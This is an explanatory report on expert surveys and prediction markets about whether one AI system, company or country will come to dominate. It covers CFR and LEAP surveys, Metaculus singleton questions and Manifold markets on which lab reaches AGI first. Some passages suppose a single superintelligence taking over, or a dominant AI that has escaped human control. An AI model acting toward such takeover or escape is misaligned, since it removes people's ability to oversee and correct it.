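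The result for a single hostile AI is also conditional on a catastrophe. According to the blog post, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of any AI catastrophe was only about 10%, so the unconditional chance of the Superintelligence scenario is much lower than the survey's figure.

In the survey, 69% said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field. The paper cautioned that they might have come to think another catastrophe would happen first, rather than lost faith in a fast takeoff. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years.

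### Two or three actors, or dozens?

Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, CFR collected 362 responses from foreign policy experts, 237 of whom answered every section. Brandt and Segal write in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR emailed its own members and those of an international network of foreign policy institutes. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84% lived in North America. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research.

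The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how "concentrated or diffused" frontier AI capabilities, meaning the most advanced at the time, would be by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from two or three actors able to build frontier systems to dozens able to do so independently. CFR divided the answers at the midpoint and reported that 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion.

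The most concentrated answer on the slider still allowed for two or three actors, so the survey could not distinguish a respondent who expected one company to be alone at the frontier from one who expected the United States and China to stay level. "Actors" could also mean companies or countries. If the only actors were three American companies, the United States would be the only country at the frontier, but no company would be alone.

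The 46% is also the share of respondents who chose concentration, not the probability they gave it. If every respondent had thought concentration 55% likely and chosen it, the figure would have been 100%.

The answers clustered toward the two ends of the 100-point scale, with only 10% between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the two groups probably disagree about how AI will improve. One group expects progress to keep coming from bigger models, more data and more computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make frontier AI smaller and cheaper.

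Respondents may also have understood diffusion differently, as Brandt and Segal acknowledge. Someone who imagined dozens of countries with models as good as today's might have chosen the diffused end, although the question was about the frontier of 2035. People in the two clusters also weren't necessarily sure of their answers. The middle of the slider suggests perhaps ten actors, so someone unsure whether there would be three or fifty might reasonably have picked one end. CFR asked about confidence separately, and Brandt and Segal say the answers showed "a high degree of epistemic humility".

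The share of respondents who expected concentration fell with age. It was 61% among the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53% among the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32% among the 95 aged 65 or older. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion depends on the large number of older people in the sample.

CFR also asked how seven events would change these expectations if they happened within three years:

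| Event | Effect on frontier AI | Respondents who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A government takes over a leading AI lab | More concentrated | Over 60% |
| A serious AI accident | More concentrated | Over 60% |
| A conflict between the United States and China | More concentrated | 53% |
| A binding international treaty | More concentrated | 43% |
| Large protests against AI | Minimal | 54% |
| An open-source release that matches the frontier | More diffused | Over 65% |
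| A coalition of countries in the Global South that shares computing power | More diffused | Over 65% |

The answers about a treaty surprised Brandt and Segal. They suggested that respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, which limits how many countries have the weapons. They thought that in a conflict, the United States and China might both invest more in AI and guard their advances more closely. In either case, more than one actor could remain at the frontier.

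A later question in the questionnaire came closer to asking about dominance. CFR asked which description best fitted the most likely AI landscape in 2035. Two of the options were "U.S. dominance" and "China dominance", and in each the other country "falls significantly behind". "Dominance" here means a large lead in AI, not control over other countries. The other options were two versions of a U.S.–China duopoly, a world with five or more actors at or near the frontier, and "other". Brandt and Segal don't mention the answers in either of their articles.

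Almost 70% of respondents chose AI labs and large technology firms as the non-state actors likely to gain the most leverage from AI. Governments weren't among the options, so respondents were comparing labs and technology firms with militant organisations, campaigners and criminal networks. This makes the result a weaker forecast of corporate dominance than it sounds. In Brandt and Segal's shorter article, 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, though these actors could do so and still be far weaker than states.

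### What the largest surveys ask

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which produced the forecasts for tasks and occupations described earlier, has a much larger and more systematic sample. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group invited around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues to take part in 2023, and 2,778 did. It paid respondents and told them in the invitation only that the topic was the future of AI progress, so that people already worried about AI would not be much more likely to reply.

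The survey has no question about how likely one developer or country is to pull ahead of the others. The most extreme outcome it covers is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which respondents gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. That outcome could include a takeover by one AI or by many, but not a company or country ruling everyone else, because some humans would still be in charge. Other questions cover risks such as inequality and AI that strengthens authoritarian rulers.

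The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can cover more topics, because the Forecasting Research Institute asks it a new set of questions roughly every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists 339 experts. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events, and about 1,400 members of the public. One set of questions was on security and geopolitics, where a question about one country's lead in AI would fit. But the forecasts the institute highlights from its sets on AI research, timelines and major risks are about other events.

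For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists predicted when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032. A few people would then control enormous wealth, but it would be divided among at least three companies.

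In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of four or more at roughly 25%. Each of these governments might have near-total control at home without being able to dominate the others.

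### How a share of votes became a probability

The first LEAP report contained an error that could easily occur with an estimate of dominance. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" progress in December 2030. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal then examined it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

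An expected share of votes differs from a chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of victory. For LEAP, suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose it. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

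An answer of 35% would give her the best expected score because LEAP scores the question by squared error. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. She could therefore answer 20% or 35%, depending on the scoring rule, and still see a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who made the same assumptions about the panel but answered 23% under LEAP's rule would see less than a 5% chance of rapid progress.

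A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing a third question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. titotal showed that this probability also differs from the chance of rapid progress, because the panel might judge wrongly. If the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, a 23% chance of rapid progress implies about a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

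Respondents may also have mixed up the questions. The question, with its descriptions of the three scenarios, was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misunderstood it. Nobody knows how many others did, so the answers can't reliably be converted back into probabilities of rapid progress.

The institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question's design by arguing that a vote can be counted in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that separating a stubborn person's own view from what that person expects other experts to say is useful. titotal replied that one question can't do this, because someone who trusts the panel and sees a 50% chance of rapid progress may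 give the same answer as someone who thinks panelists vote at random. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a separate question about the panel's vote that the institute could score. Both sides agreed that the error affected only one of the report's 18 questions and did not overturn its main findings.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer format for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, though this is the probability of a vote, not of AGI itself. The institute then asked when the vote would go this way, assuming that it did, and the median year was 2050. The article's heading gives 2050 as the forecast for AGI and leaves out the condition. An expert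 who gave both median answers would see only a 40% chance of such a vote by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

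## Forecasting questions on a single dominant AI or company

Questions on forecasting platforms address dominance more directly than the surveys do. On Metaculus, people forecast whether one AI system will produce most of the world's output, whether an AI company will dominate the world economy, and whether an AI company will become a military power. On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, people bet on whether a single superintelligence will outgrow every government. The latest estimates range from 5% to 64%, each based on 18 to 78 participants.

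### One AI system and half the world's output

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) borrows Bostrom's term "singleton" for a question about economic output. According to the main criterion, as quoted by Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, the answer is Yes if more than half of world output "can be attributed to the single most powerful AI system" within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that raises economic growth to between 20% and 30% a year.

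An AI could meet this criterion without being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, for example if it did half the world's work while governments taxed it, regulated it and could still switch it off. A world government that ruled over dozens of competing AIs would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the Metaculus question would resolve No. The word "attributed" is also open to interpretation. If thousands of hospitals and factories rent the same model, somebody has to decide how much of their output is the model's, and whether its many copies and versions are a single system.

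Pfau reported a community prediction of 45% around August 2024. In October 2024 Metaculus showed 50% from 54 forecasters, with the middle half of their answers between 17% and 74%. By November 2025 the figure had fallen to 33%, from 59 forecasters. Five new forecasters could hardly have caused the whole drop, because if every forecast counted equally and the answers between 17% and 50% were evenly spread, five new low forecasts would have lowered the median only to about 44%. Some of the earlier forecasters probably changed their minds, or the extra weight Metaculus gives to recent forecasts magnified the effect of the new ones. The question had three comments after two years, so forecasters have left little explanation.

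People will probably have to stop updating their forecasts on this singleton question before transformative AI exists, because forecasting ends in January 2035. Metaculus plans to settle the question in January 2050, which may also be too early. On Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), the median forecast in July 2025 was June 2037, with a 25% chance that it would come after May 2059. A copy of that question on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a median of May 2040 from 169 forecasters in February 2026.

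The late date also makes the 33% harder to interpret. In Pfau's quotation, any outcome other than a Yes counts as a No. A forecaster might think transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving in time and count its failure to arrive as a No. An answer of 33% would then imply a 55% chance of a singleton if transformative AI does arrive (0.33 ÷ 0.6). A forecaster who assumed it would arrive and gave the same answer would put that chance at 33%.

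### AI companies five years after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Will Aldred, who wrote questions for it, announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. He thought the leaders of AGI companies were "deliberately vague" about how much power their companies would have. Two of the questions deal with this: *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* and *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

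| Date | Company dominates the economy (forecasters) | Company is a military power (forecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7% (32) | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7% (54) | 10% (55) |
| July 2025 | 3% (58) | |
| November 2025 | 6% (70) | 6% (59) |
| June 2026 | 5% (78) | 5% (65) |

A minority of forecasters put the probability of dominance well above these medians. In the 2024 reading of the economic question, the mean Metaculus forecast was 14.1%, twice the median. If all 32 forecasts counted equally, the higher half must have averaged at least 21%. In July 2025, the median was 3%, but a quarter of the forecasts were still 14% or higher. On the military question, a quarter of Metaculus forecasts were 26% or higher in early 2025.

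Neither title gives the threshold for resolving its question, and the answer depends heavily on that threshold. A company with 5% of world output would be several times larger than any company today, but others would still produce the remaining 95%. A "military power" might mean a company whose drones could hold off a small state, or one that could defeat the United States.

Unless otherwise stated, the questions in the series are conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction. For most Metaculus forecasters, this changes little. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance of human extinction five years after AGI, from 168 forecasters, which would lower a conditional 5% to 4.95% overall. The condition could matter much more to Aldred, who put his "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, at around 60%. If he meant extinction soon after AGI, a conditional 5% would be only 2%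 overall.

A country might also dominate through AI without any company becoming a power itself. In November 2025, 80 Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the American government would take control of an AI company or project in the United States before 2029. Any military power such a project produced would belong to the state.

The question in the series closest to dominance by a country is *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* In October 2025, 34 forecasters put the chance of a yes at 30%. A state that could disarm its nuclear rivals would be well on the way to a decisive strategic advantage. But deterrence could also fail on all sides at once, leaving several countries vulnerable and none dominant.

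### How 33% and 5% can both be right

In November 2025, the singleton question stood at 33% and the question about a company dominating the economy stood at 6%. The company forecast fell to 5% by June 2026. These figures can be consistent, mainly because the questions involve different rates of economic growth. The singleton question on Metaculus requires AI that brings growth of 20% to 30% a year, while the company question requires only AGI. In October 2026, the median forecast for annual world growth five years after AGI was 7.41%, from 35 forecasters.

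The faster the world economy grows, the more easily one AI can reach half of world output. At 25% a year, the economy triples in five years. If the old economy stays the same size, about two-thirds of all output is new, and one AI can pass half of the total by producing three-quarters of the new part. At 7.41% a year, the economy grows by 43% in five years, so only 30% of output is new. An AI responsible for all of this growth would be far short of half unless it also replaced much of the existing business.

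The dominant AI also might not make its developer dominant. A government could own it, or it could have escaped human control. Thousands of businesses could rent it cheaply and keep most of the income for themselves. Suppose a forecaster believes that, given AGI, there is a 25% chance of explosive growth soon enough to matter. If it happens, there is a 33% chance that one AI produces most of the world's output, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that a company dominates the economy as a result. Ignoring other routes to corporate dominance, the chance of all three is

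0.25 × 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.05.

This forecaster could answer 33% to the first question and 5% to the second without contradiction.

The real forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and they were not all the same people. Metaculus forecasts on AI have been inconsistent before. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* noticed that forecasters expected superintelligence about ten months after the first, weak form of AGI, but "strong" AGI eleven years after it. Another commenter replied that people had already pointed this out at least twice.

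A smaller inconsistency remained in October 2026. The median forecast for a weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median forecast for the time from then to superintelligence was 28 months. Together, these put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first fully general AI. Adding medians gives only a rough date, but an AI far better than people at almost everything should not arrive before one that matches them.

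### Manifold's market on a single superintelligence

The Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is based on Anthis's claim about a unipolar takeoff. It stood at 64% in April 2025, with 18 traders and a closing date of 2300. In December 2025 the probability and number of traders were the same, so probably nobody had placed a bet in between. People had traded a total of 321 units of play money, about a third of the 1,000 units Manifold was offering each new user.

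The market's creator will settle it by personal judgement, taking account of clarifications from Anthis. In the comments, Anthis explained that the answer is Yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second one, however close the race between developers was beforehand.

A user objected that one superintelligence might be far better than people in a hundred fields and another in a largely different set, with neither general enough to become a singleton. Anthis replied that a superintelligence must also be an AGI, because otherwise the market would need many special exceptions to keep existing AIs from qualifying. He agreed that specialisation could affect the odds.

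This test is easier to meet than producing half of the world's output within five years, so it is unsurprising that the number is higher than the one on Metaculus. The 64% is also not independent of Anthis's own estimate, because the labels beside his comments show that he had bet on Yes. In a market this small, one committed trader can move the price a lot.

### The trouble with distant settlement dates

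Few people forecast on these questions. About 1,900 have forecast a date for AGI on Metaculus, but only 59 have forecast on the singleton question. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020) has 451 forecasters even though it settles in 2300, so the long wait for an answer cannot be the only reason so few people forecast on the others.

Ambiguous wording is common on both platforms. Pfau roughly guessed in 2024 that a third of Metaculus questions about AI, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift his own probability by more than 10%. He thought fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets were contentious. The problem gets worse over decades, because the people who know what a question meant may have moved on. Aldred, for example, left Metaculus soon after the series began.

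Metaculus acknowledges that its forecasters have "less of a track record" on long-term questions. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* argued that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to have any validity over such periods, especially for events with no precedent. Aldred advised accepting the community prediction on short-term geopolitical questions, but examining forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to some of the long-term ones. That reasoning is hard to examine here because, in June 2026, Metaculus listed only 20 comments on the military question and one on the economic question, which had 78 forecasters.

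Prediction market prices can also stay wrong even when traders can see the error, because a bet ties up money until the market settles or the trader finds a buyer. At a price of 64%, a contract that pays one unit if the answer is No costs 0.36. A trader who thinks the true chance of a No is 50% expects a profit of 39%. If the market settled in 2050, that would be about 1.4% a year from late 2026, less than the trader could earn elsewhere.

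Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* has the same problem. It covers five broad futures, from AI that fizzles out to human extinction, and settles in 2150. Its creator wrote that 2050 might be too early to know the answer, but that both dates were "too late for profit-seeking bets". In the comments, one trader discussed a profit that would arrive "in 120 years". Another replied that people can bet on the perceived probability rising and sell long before the end. This works only if somebody wants to buy, which is doubtful in a market where months pass without a trade.

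Some bets would also be worthless to the winner. A commenter on a forum post of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, offered to bet on when AGI would arrive, but conceded that such bets don't work for people who expect doom or utopia soon afterwards. If those people are right, they will either be dead or already have everything they want, so they would gain little from winning.

This can push down the price of a bet on one dominant AI. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance that a single superintelligence takes over and makes money worthless, a 20% chance that a single superintelligence emerges and money keeps its value, and a 50% chance of neither. The trader thinks a Yes is 50% likely. But money is useful only in the last two cases, and in those the chance of a Yes is 20/70, or about 29%. A trader who cares only about profit should pay no more than 29% of the contract's payout. Metaculus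 forecasters don't bet money, but those who care about their scores have a similar reason to ignore futures in which nobody will be around to calculate the scores.

A defender of these questions can reply that the answers still show which futures people consider more likely. Many of the problems affect every question in the *Five Years After AGI* series, and a forecaster who is careless because the answer is ten years away has no obvious reason to be more careless about companies than about nuclear weapons. Forecasters give a 5% chance that a company will dominate the economy, which is about the same as their estimate for human mind uploading (4.5%, from 85 forecasters), a little below that for a third world war (8%, from 60) and far below that for the failure of nuclear deterrence (30%, from 34).

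The large gap between 5% and 30% is some evidence that this crowd thinks AI is more likely to upset the military balance between states than to lead to a company taking over the economy. The small gaps mean little, because different people answered each question, in different months. Comparisons between platforms are even weaker evidence. Manifold's 64% and Metaculus's 33% are for different events with different deadlines, and they come from different forecasters with different incentives.

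## Forecasts of which company builds AGI first

Metaculus forecasters think Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is the most likely company to build AGI first, but give it only about a one-in-three chance. Some prediction markets have favoured OpenAI, perhaps partly because they are decided by which company first shows AGI in public. None of these forecasts covers how far ahead the winner would be.

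### Alphabet's narrow lead on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) has six options, and three companies hold most of the probability:

| Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | All others | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between August and mid-November 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 61 |
| Late November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 61 |
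| June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 78 |

Anthropic gained 8.7 points between November and June and passed OpenAI, but its gain did not come from OpenAI. About two points came from Alphabet and nearly seven from organisations outside the top three. The three companies' combined share rose from 74% to 81%, which means forecasters had become more confident that one of them would build AGI first, though not about which one.

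The forecasters left few comments to explain the change. Anthropic's models were doing well at the time. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page that tracks trading on Polymarket, listed an 85% price for Anthropic having the best model at the end of June 2026. The 17 people who joined after November may also have had a large effect, because recent forecasts get extra weight.

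The gap between 85% and 26% shows that a lead in current models has little effect on these forecasts. In June 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of December 2032 for the arrival of AGI, which left more than six years for the companies' ranking to change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by October the number of forecasters on Metaculus's question about which company will build AGI first had grown to 98.

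### The first to show it in public

Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* had a different favourite:

| Option | April 2025 (51 traders) | November 2025 (60 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI/Microsoft | 31% | 29% |
| Google | 20% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 16% | 12% |
| xAI or another project led by Elon Musk | 12% | 10% |
| Another company | 10% | 10% |
| A government or group of governments | 9% | 9% |
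| Meta | 1.2% | 6% |
| A university, non-profit or independent researcher | 0.9% | 0.7% |

To count as AGI, an AI must match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, at salaries up to the median for each job. A widespread consensus among AI researchers that AGI exists would override this test. The winner must also reveal its system through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other evidence that outsiders can verify.

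If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. The prices therefore mix two forecasts. Suppose a trader sees a 40% chance of AGI in time. She gives OpenAI a 40% chance of revealing it first if it arrives, and a 20% chance of having made the most progress if it doesn't. Her fair price for OpenAI is

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28,

close to the November price, though she thinks OpenAI has a much better chance than that if AGI arrives by the deadline.

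Under Manifold's rules, a joint project counts as a win for the partner that leads the research, even if another supplies the money and computers. If no partner clearly leads, the win goes to the one higher on the market's list of options, which has OpenAI and Microsoft at the top and governments and universities at the bottom. A project that Google and a government ran as equals would therefore count as a win for Google.

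### Contracts on announcing AGI

Other contracts require only an announcement. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page on the site of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, gives the rules of a Kalshi contract that pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The company must use those words or close equivalents, and "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" doesn't count. In June 2026 the price was 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

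These prices imply an earlier date than the Metaculus forecast from the same month, which had a median of December 2032. Different definitions of AGI may explain some of the gap. A company can also announce AGI before most people would agree that it has built it.

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* covers a Kalshi contract on OpenAI alone. In April 2026 traders gave OpenAI a 15% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The chance for any company before 2030 was 71%, in a reading taken two months apart from the OpenAI one. Ignoring that gap, the two figures imply about a 62% chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 if any company does (0.44 ÷ 0.71). That is nearly three times the chance Metaculus forecasters gave OpenAI of building AGI first, though the 62% includes cases where another company gets there before OpenAI.

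Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce it has achieved AGI before 2027 stood at 12% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). Struct counted 504 traders and about $78,000 in total trades. The price had changed little since late 2025, when the technology publication The Information reported 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket for an announcement in 2026.

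*Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warned that OpenAI might announce AGI as a marketing strategy. Even a correctly priced contract would then overstate the chance that OpenAI achieves AGI. The post said the contract probably also overstated the chance of anyone achieving AGI that year, but this claim is less secure because the contract covers only OpenAI.

### One race, three winners

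The contracts also differ in who settles them. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket relies on votes by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and those who vote with the losing side forfeit some of their holdings. Voters therefore have a reason to vote as they expect others to, even if they read the rules differently.

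| Contract | Who decides | What counts | Can an unreleased model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | Kalshi staff | An explicit official announcement | Yes, if the company announces it |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | UMA owners | An announcement by OpenAI or its official representative | Yes, if OpenAI announces it |
| Manifold, first to reveal | The market's creator, who must follow any consensus among researchers | Ability that outsiders can verify | Only after a public demonstration or other evidence |

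Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* was stricter about unreleased models. Its creator would judge only models he or she could use, or restricted models whose abilities were reliably known. If two of the listed companies merged, the creator would split the payout. In April 2025, 43 traders gave OpenAI a 32% chance, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%.

Suppose Company A builds AGI in January and uses it only for its own research. In March, Company B announces that its weaker model is AGI. In June, Company C demonstrates a system that outside researchers accept as AGI. Company A fits the title of the Metaculus question, which is about the first company to develop AGI. Kalshi's contract on any company would pay out because of Company B's announcement, and Manifold's market on the first to reveal AGI would pay out on Company C.

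Even before anyone builds AGI, the favourite can depend on whether the rule counts the first company to build it or the first to reveal it. A forecaster might give Google a 40% chance of building AGI first and OpenAI 35%. The forecaster might also think that Google, if first, has a 30% chance of keeping its system secret until OpenAI reveals one, and that OpenAI would reveal its own at once. Google's chance of being first to reveal AGI is then 28% (0.4 × 0.7), and OpenAI's is 47% (35% plus the 12% that Google loses).

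The real markets show some signs of this. In late 2025, OpenAI led Manifold's market on revealing AGI, but The Information found that Google DeepMind led two other Manifold markets on developing it. In May 2026, the 11 traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a market managed by an AI system, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI a 14% chance each of officially announcing AGI before 2027. Google DeepMind was last at 12%, though its parent company led on Metaculus. A two-point gap in such a small market is weak evidence, and in March all four companies were between 10% and 12% on Manifold.

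### Did OpenAI announce AGI in September 2026?

In November 2025, 371 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim AGI by the end of the year, and none did. OpenAI came much closer to claiming it on 3 September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience at the launch of GPT-6 Astra to "the AGI era". He also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

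Huang's statement doesn't meet Kalshi's criteria, because he didn't claim that Nvidia had achieved AGI and wasn't speaking for OpenAI. Brockman's doesn't seem to meet them either, because he gave a personal opinion rather than an official company announcement. Polymarket's rule is looser, since it accepts a statement from an official representative, which a company's president could be. But Brockman would still have to announce that OpenAI had created AGI, and "for me personally" suggests that he wasn't doing so.

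Press coverage doesn't settle the matter. The headline of *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) attributed the claim of an "AGI era" to the company. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) insisted that OpenAI had made no official declaration and read Brockman's words as a claim about how people may one day look back on the launch. Polymarket's rules refer to both official information and a consensus of credible reporting, but include no procedure for when the two conflict. Partly for this reason, ClearMarket had given the contract a C for clarity three months earlier.

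A rule based on achievement would also have been hard to apply. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A judge relying on this benchmark would first have to choose a set-up.

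### Universities and new laboratories

Metaculus forecasters give universities, non-profits and governments only a small chance of building AGI first. MaxR's Metaculus question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* asked whether that group would be part of a university. In October 2024 the community prediction was 4%, from 92 forecasters. The probabilities on companion questions were 89% for a for-profit corporation, 10% for a non-profit and 10% for a government project.

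With the 4% for a university, these estimates add up to 113%. The total can exceed 100% because the categories overlap, since a non-profit can control a for-profit company, as OpenAI's did. But people who consider each possibility separately may also overestimate the unlikely ones, in which case 4% is too high. Manifold traders gave universities, non-profits and independent researchers a combined chance of less than 1%. However, their market covers only the years to 2030, and its rule on joint projects ranks universities last.

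Metaculus has a related question about transformative AI, which it defines by its effect on economic growth. In July 2025, forecasters on *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) also gave universities a 4% chance, with 5% for the open-source community and 76% for for-profit groups. The question had 104 forecasters by June 2026.

In April 2026, 88 traders on Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* put a 67% chance on AGI coming from a company that sells access to its models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Two months later, Metaculus forecasters gave those three companies together 81%. Manifold's figure may be lower partly because of the words "primary product", since Google earns most of its money from advertising, although the market's creator lists Google Gemini as an example that counts.

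A newcomer could also join the leaders. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers labs that become leaders within two years of their founding. Early on, 14 forecasters gave a 56% chance of at least two such labs. The forecast was 59% in November 2025, with 33 forecasters, and had fallen to 50% by June 2026, with 41. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), had a median forecast in November 2025 of six frontier labs at the end of that year.

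Joining the leading labs is much easier than beating them, so these figures don't necessarily imply a more open field than the 19% that Metaculus forecasters gave to everyone outside the top three. One definition of "leading lab" written for forecasting questions includes any lab that has recently used at least 1% of the computing power of the largest training run ever. A lab could meet that standard and still have almost no chance of building AGI first.

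Established labs could also join forces, though forecasters don't expect them all to cooperate even on safety. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* is about collaboration on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030. In June 2026, the community prediction was 11%, from 51 forecasters.

### From first place to dominance

The probability that a company will build AGI first doesn't show how large its lead would be. Suppose a forecaster gives three companies chances of a third, a quarter and a fifth. The forecaster could be sure that all three will reach AGI within weeks of one another, with small accidents deciding the order. The same probabilities could come from a forecaster who is sure that one company will find a method that puts it two years ahead, but can't tell which. Even a company with a 95% chance of being first might be expected to win by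 only a week.

The distribution partly reflects the leads that forecasters can see today. If they believed that Alphabet was two years ahead and AGI was one year away, they would give Alphabet far more than 33%. But they could miss a lead that a company kept secret, and a company could gain a new lead before AGI arrives.

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that one company would dominate the world economy. Multiplying this by each company's chance of building AGI first gives a rough estimate of that company's chance of dominating, given AGI. The result is about 1.7% for Alphabet (0.331 × 0.05), 1.3% for Anthropic and 1.1% for OpenAI. This assumes that only the company that builds AGI first can dominate, and that its chance of succeeding is the same whichever company it is.

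Both assumptions could be wrong. A company with more money and computing power might find it easier to turn first place into dominance, and a rival might overtake the first company or buy it. Manifold's rules include the example of Meta acquiring Anthropic. If Anthropic's researchers then led the work on the first AGI, the market would resolve to Anthropic, even though Meta would own the AGI.

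## Forecasts of whether the United States or China gets there first

Most forecasts favour the United States to build AGI before China. Very few people have answered exactly that question, though, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts about companies, economic growth or rankings of current models. Chinese models currently trail American ones by about three to nine months, depending on who is measuring and how.

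### Probabilities for the two countries

The Metaculus question on which company will develop AGI first provides an indirect estimate for each country. In June 2026, its 78 forecasters gave Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 81% chance. All three are American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This implies at least 81% for the United States and at most 19% for China. China's share is probably a good deal smaller, because the 19% also covers Meta, xAI and every other organisation in the world.

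A Manifold market on economic growth, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, is less favourable to the United States. Its 25 traders gave the United States 39%, China 22% and Singapore 6%. The market runs until 2070, and the winner is the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate of more than 30% for at least a quarter. A small, rich country that rented American AI might reach that rate before the United States. An ordinary recovery could also meet the threshold, as the American economy did in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after pandemic lockdowns.

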